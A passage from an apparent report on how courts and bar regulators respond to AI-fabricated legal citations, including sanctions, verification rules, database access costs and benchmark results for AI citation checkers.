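- California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address false output. Its State Bar has also proposed that lawyers must verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, but had not adopted the change by October 2026.
- Texas's highest civil court gave preliminary approval in June 2026 to rules under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.
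- Florida has a rule that filings must verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Of these, only the Texas proposal expressly mentions holdings. Its term "fabricated" clearly covers the principle in *Leiske* that appeared nowhere in *Perconti*, but it may not cover a real holding that a lawyer stated too broadly. The duty in *Noland* fits an overstated holding better because it concerns whether the authority supports the proposition.

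The federal appeals courts have relied more on sanctions. Vaquill reports that the Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and indicated that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It instructed lawyers who discover such an error to tell the court and the other side immediately and to disclose where the error came from.

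### Checking without a subscription

Everyone who signs a filing has to check it, but some have less access than others to the opinions it cites. PACER, the official system for American federal court records, charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search. CourtListener, the Free Law Project's free service, has a large but incomplete collection of opinions. Liu and colleagues note that it does not show whether a precedent is still good law.

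Gaps in case databases can lead automatic checkers to flag correct citations as false. The LePhantomCite test set contains 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup does not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 did better because it tended to check other sources before deciding.

Liu and colleagues also blame limited access for the agents' poor results on wrong page numbers, since official page numbers often come from commercial publishers. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. But limited access can only be part of the explanation, because Verma's models had the text of the cited page, and GPT-5.4 with its reasoning set to high still missed 40% of the wrong-page citations in court opinions.

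Canada has a simpler system. CanLII, a free database run by a non-profit, has nearly complete coverage of court decisions since 2001. An Ontario tribunal wrote that checking whether an AI-cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". People can also read the decision there, though those without legal training may still struggle to work out the holding.

In the United States, people without lawyers account for 885 of the 1,492 entries in Vaquill's count. They could benefit most from an automatic checker but would also have the most trouble with its false alerts. If a checker flags a real case because it is missing from CourtListener, a lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can quickly confirm that the case exists, but a litigant without a subscription may have to pay for the opinion or drop a valid citation.
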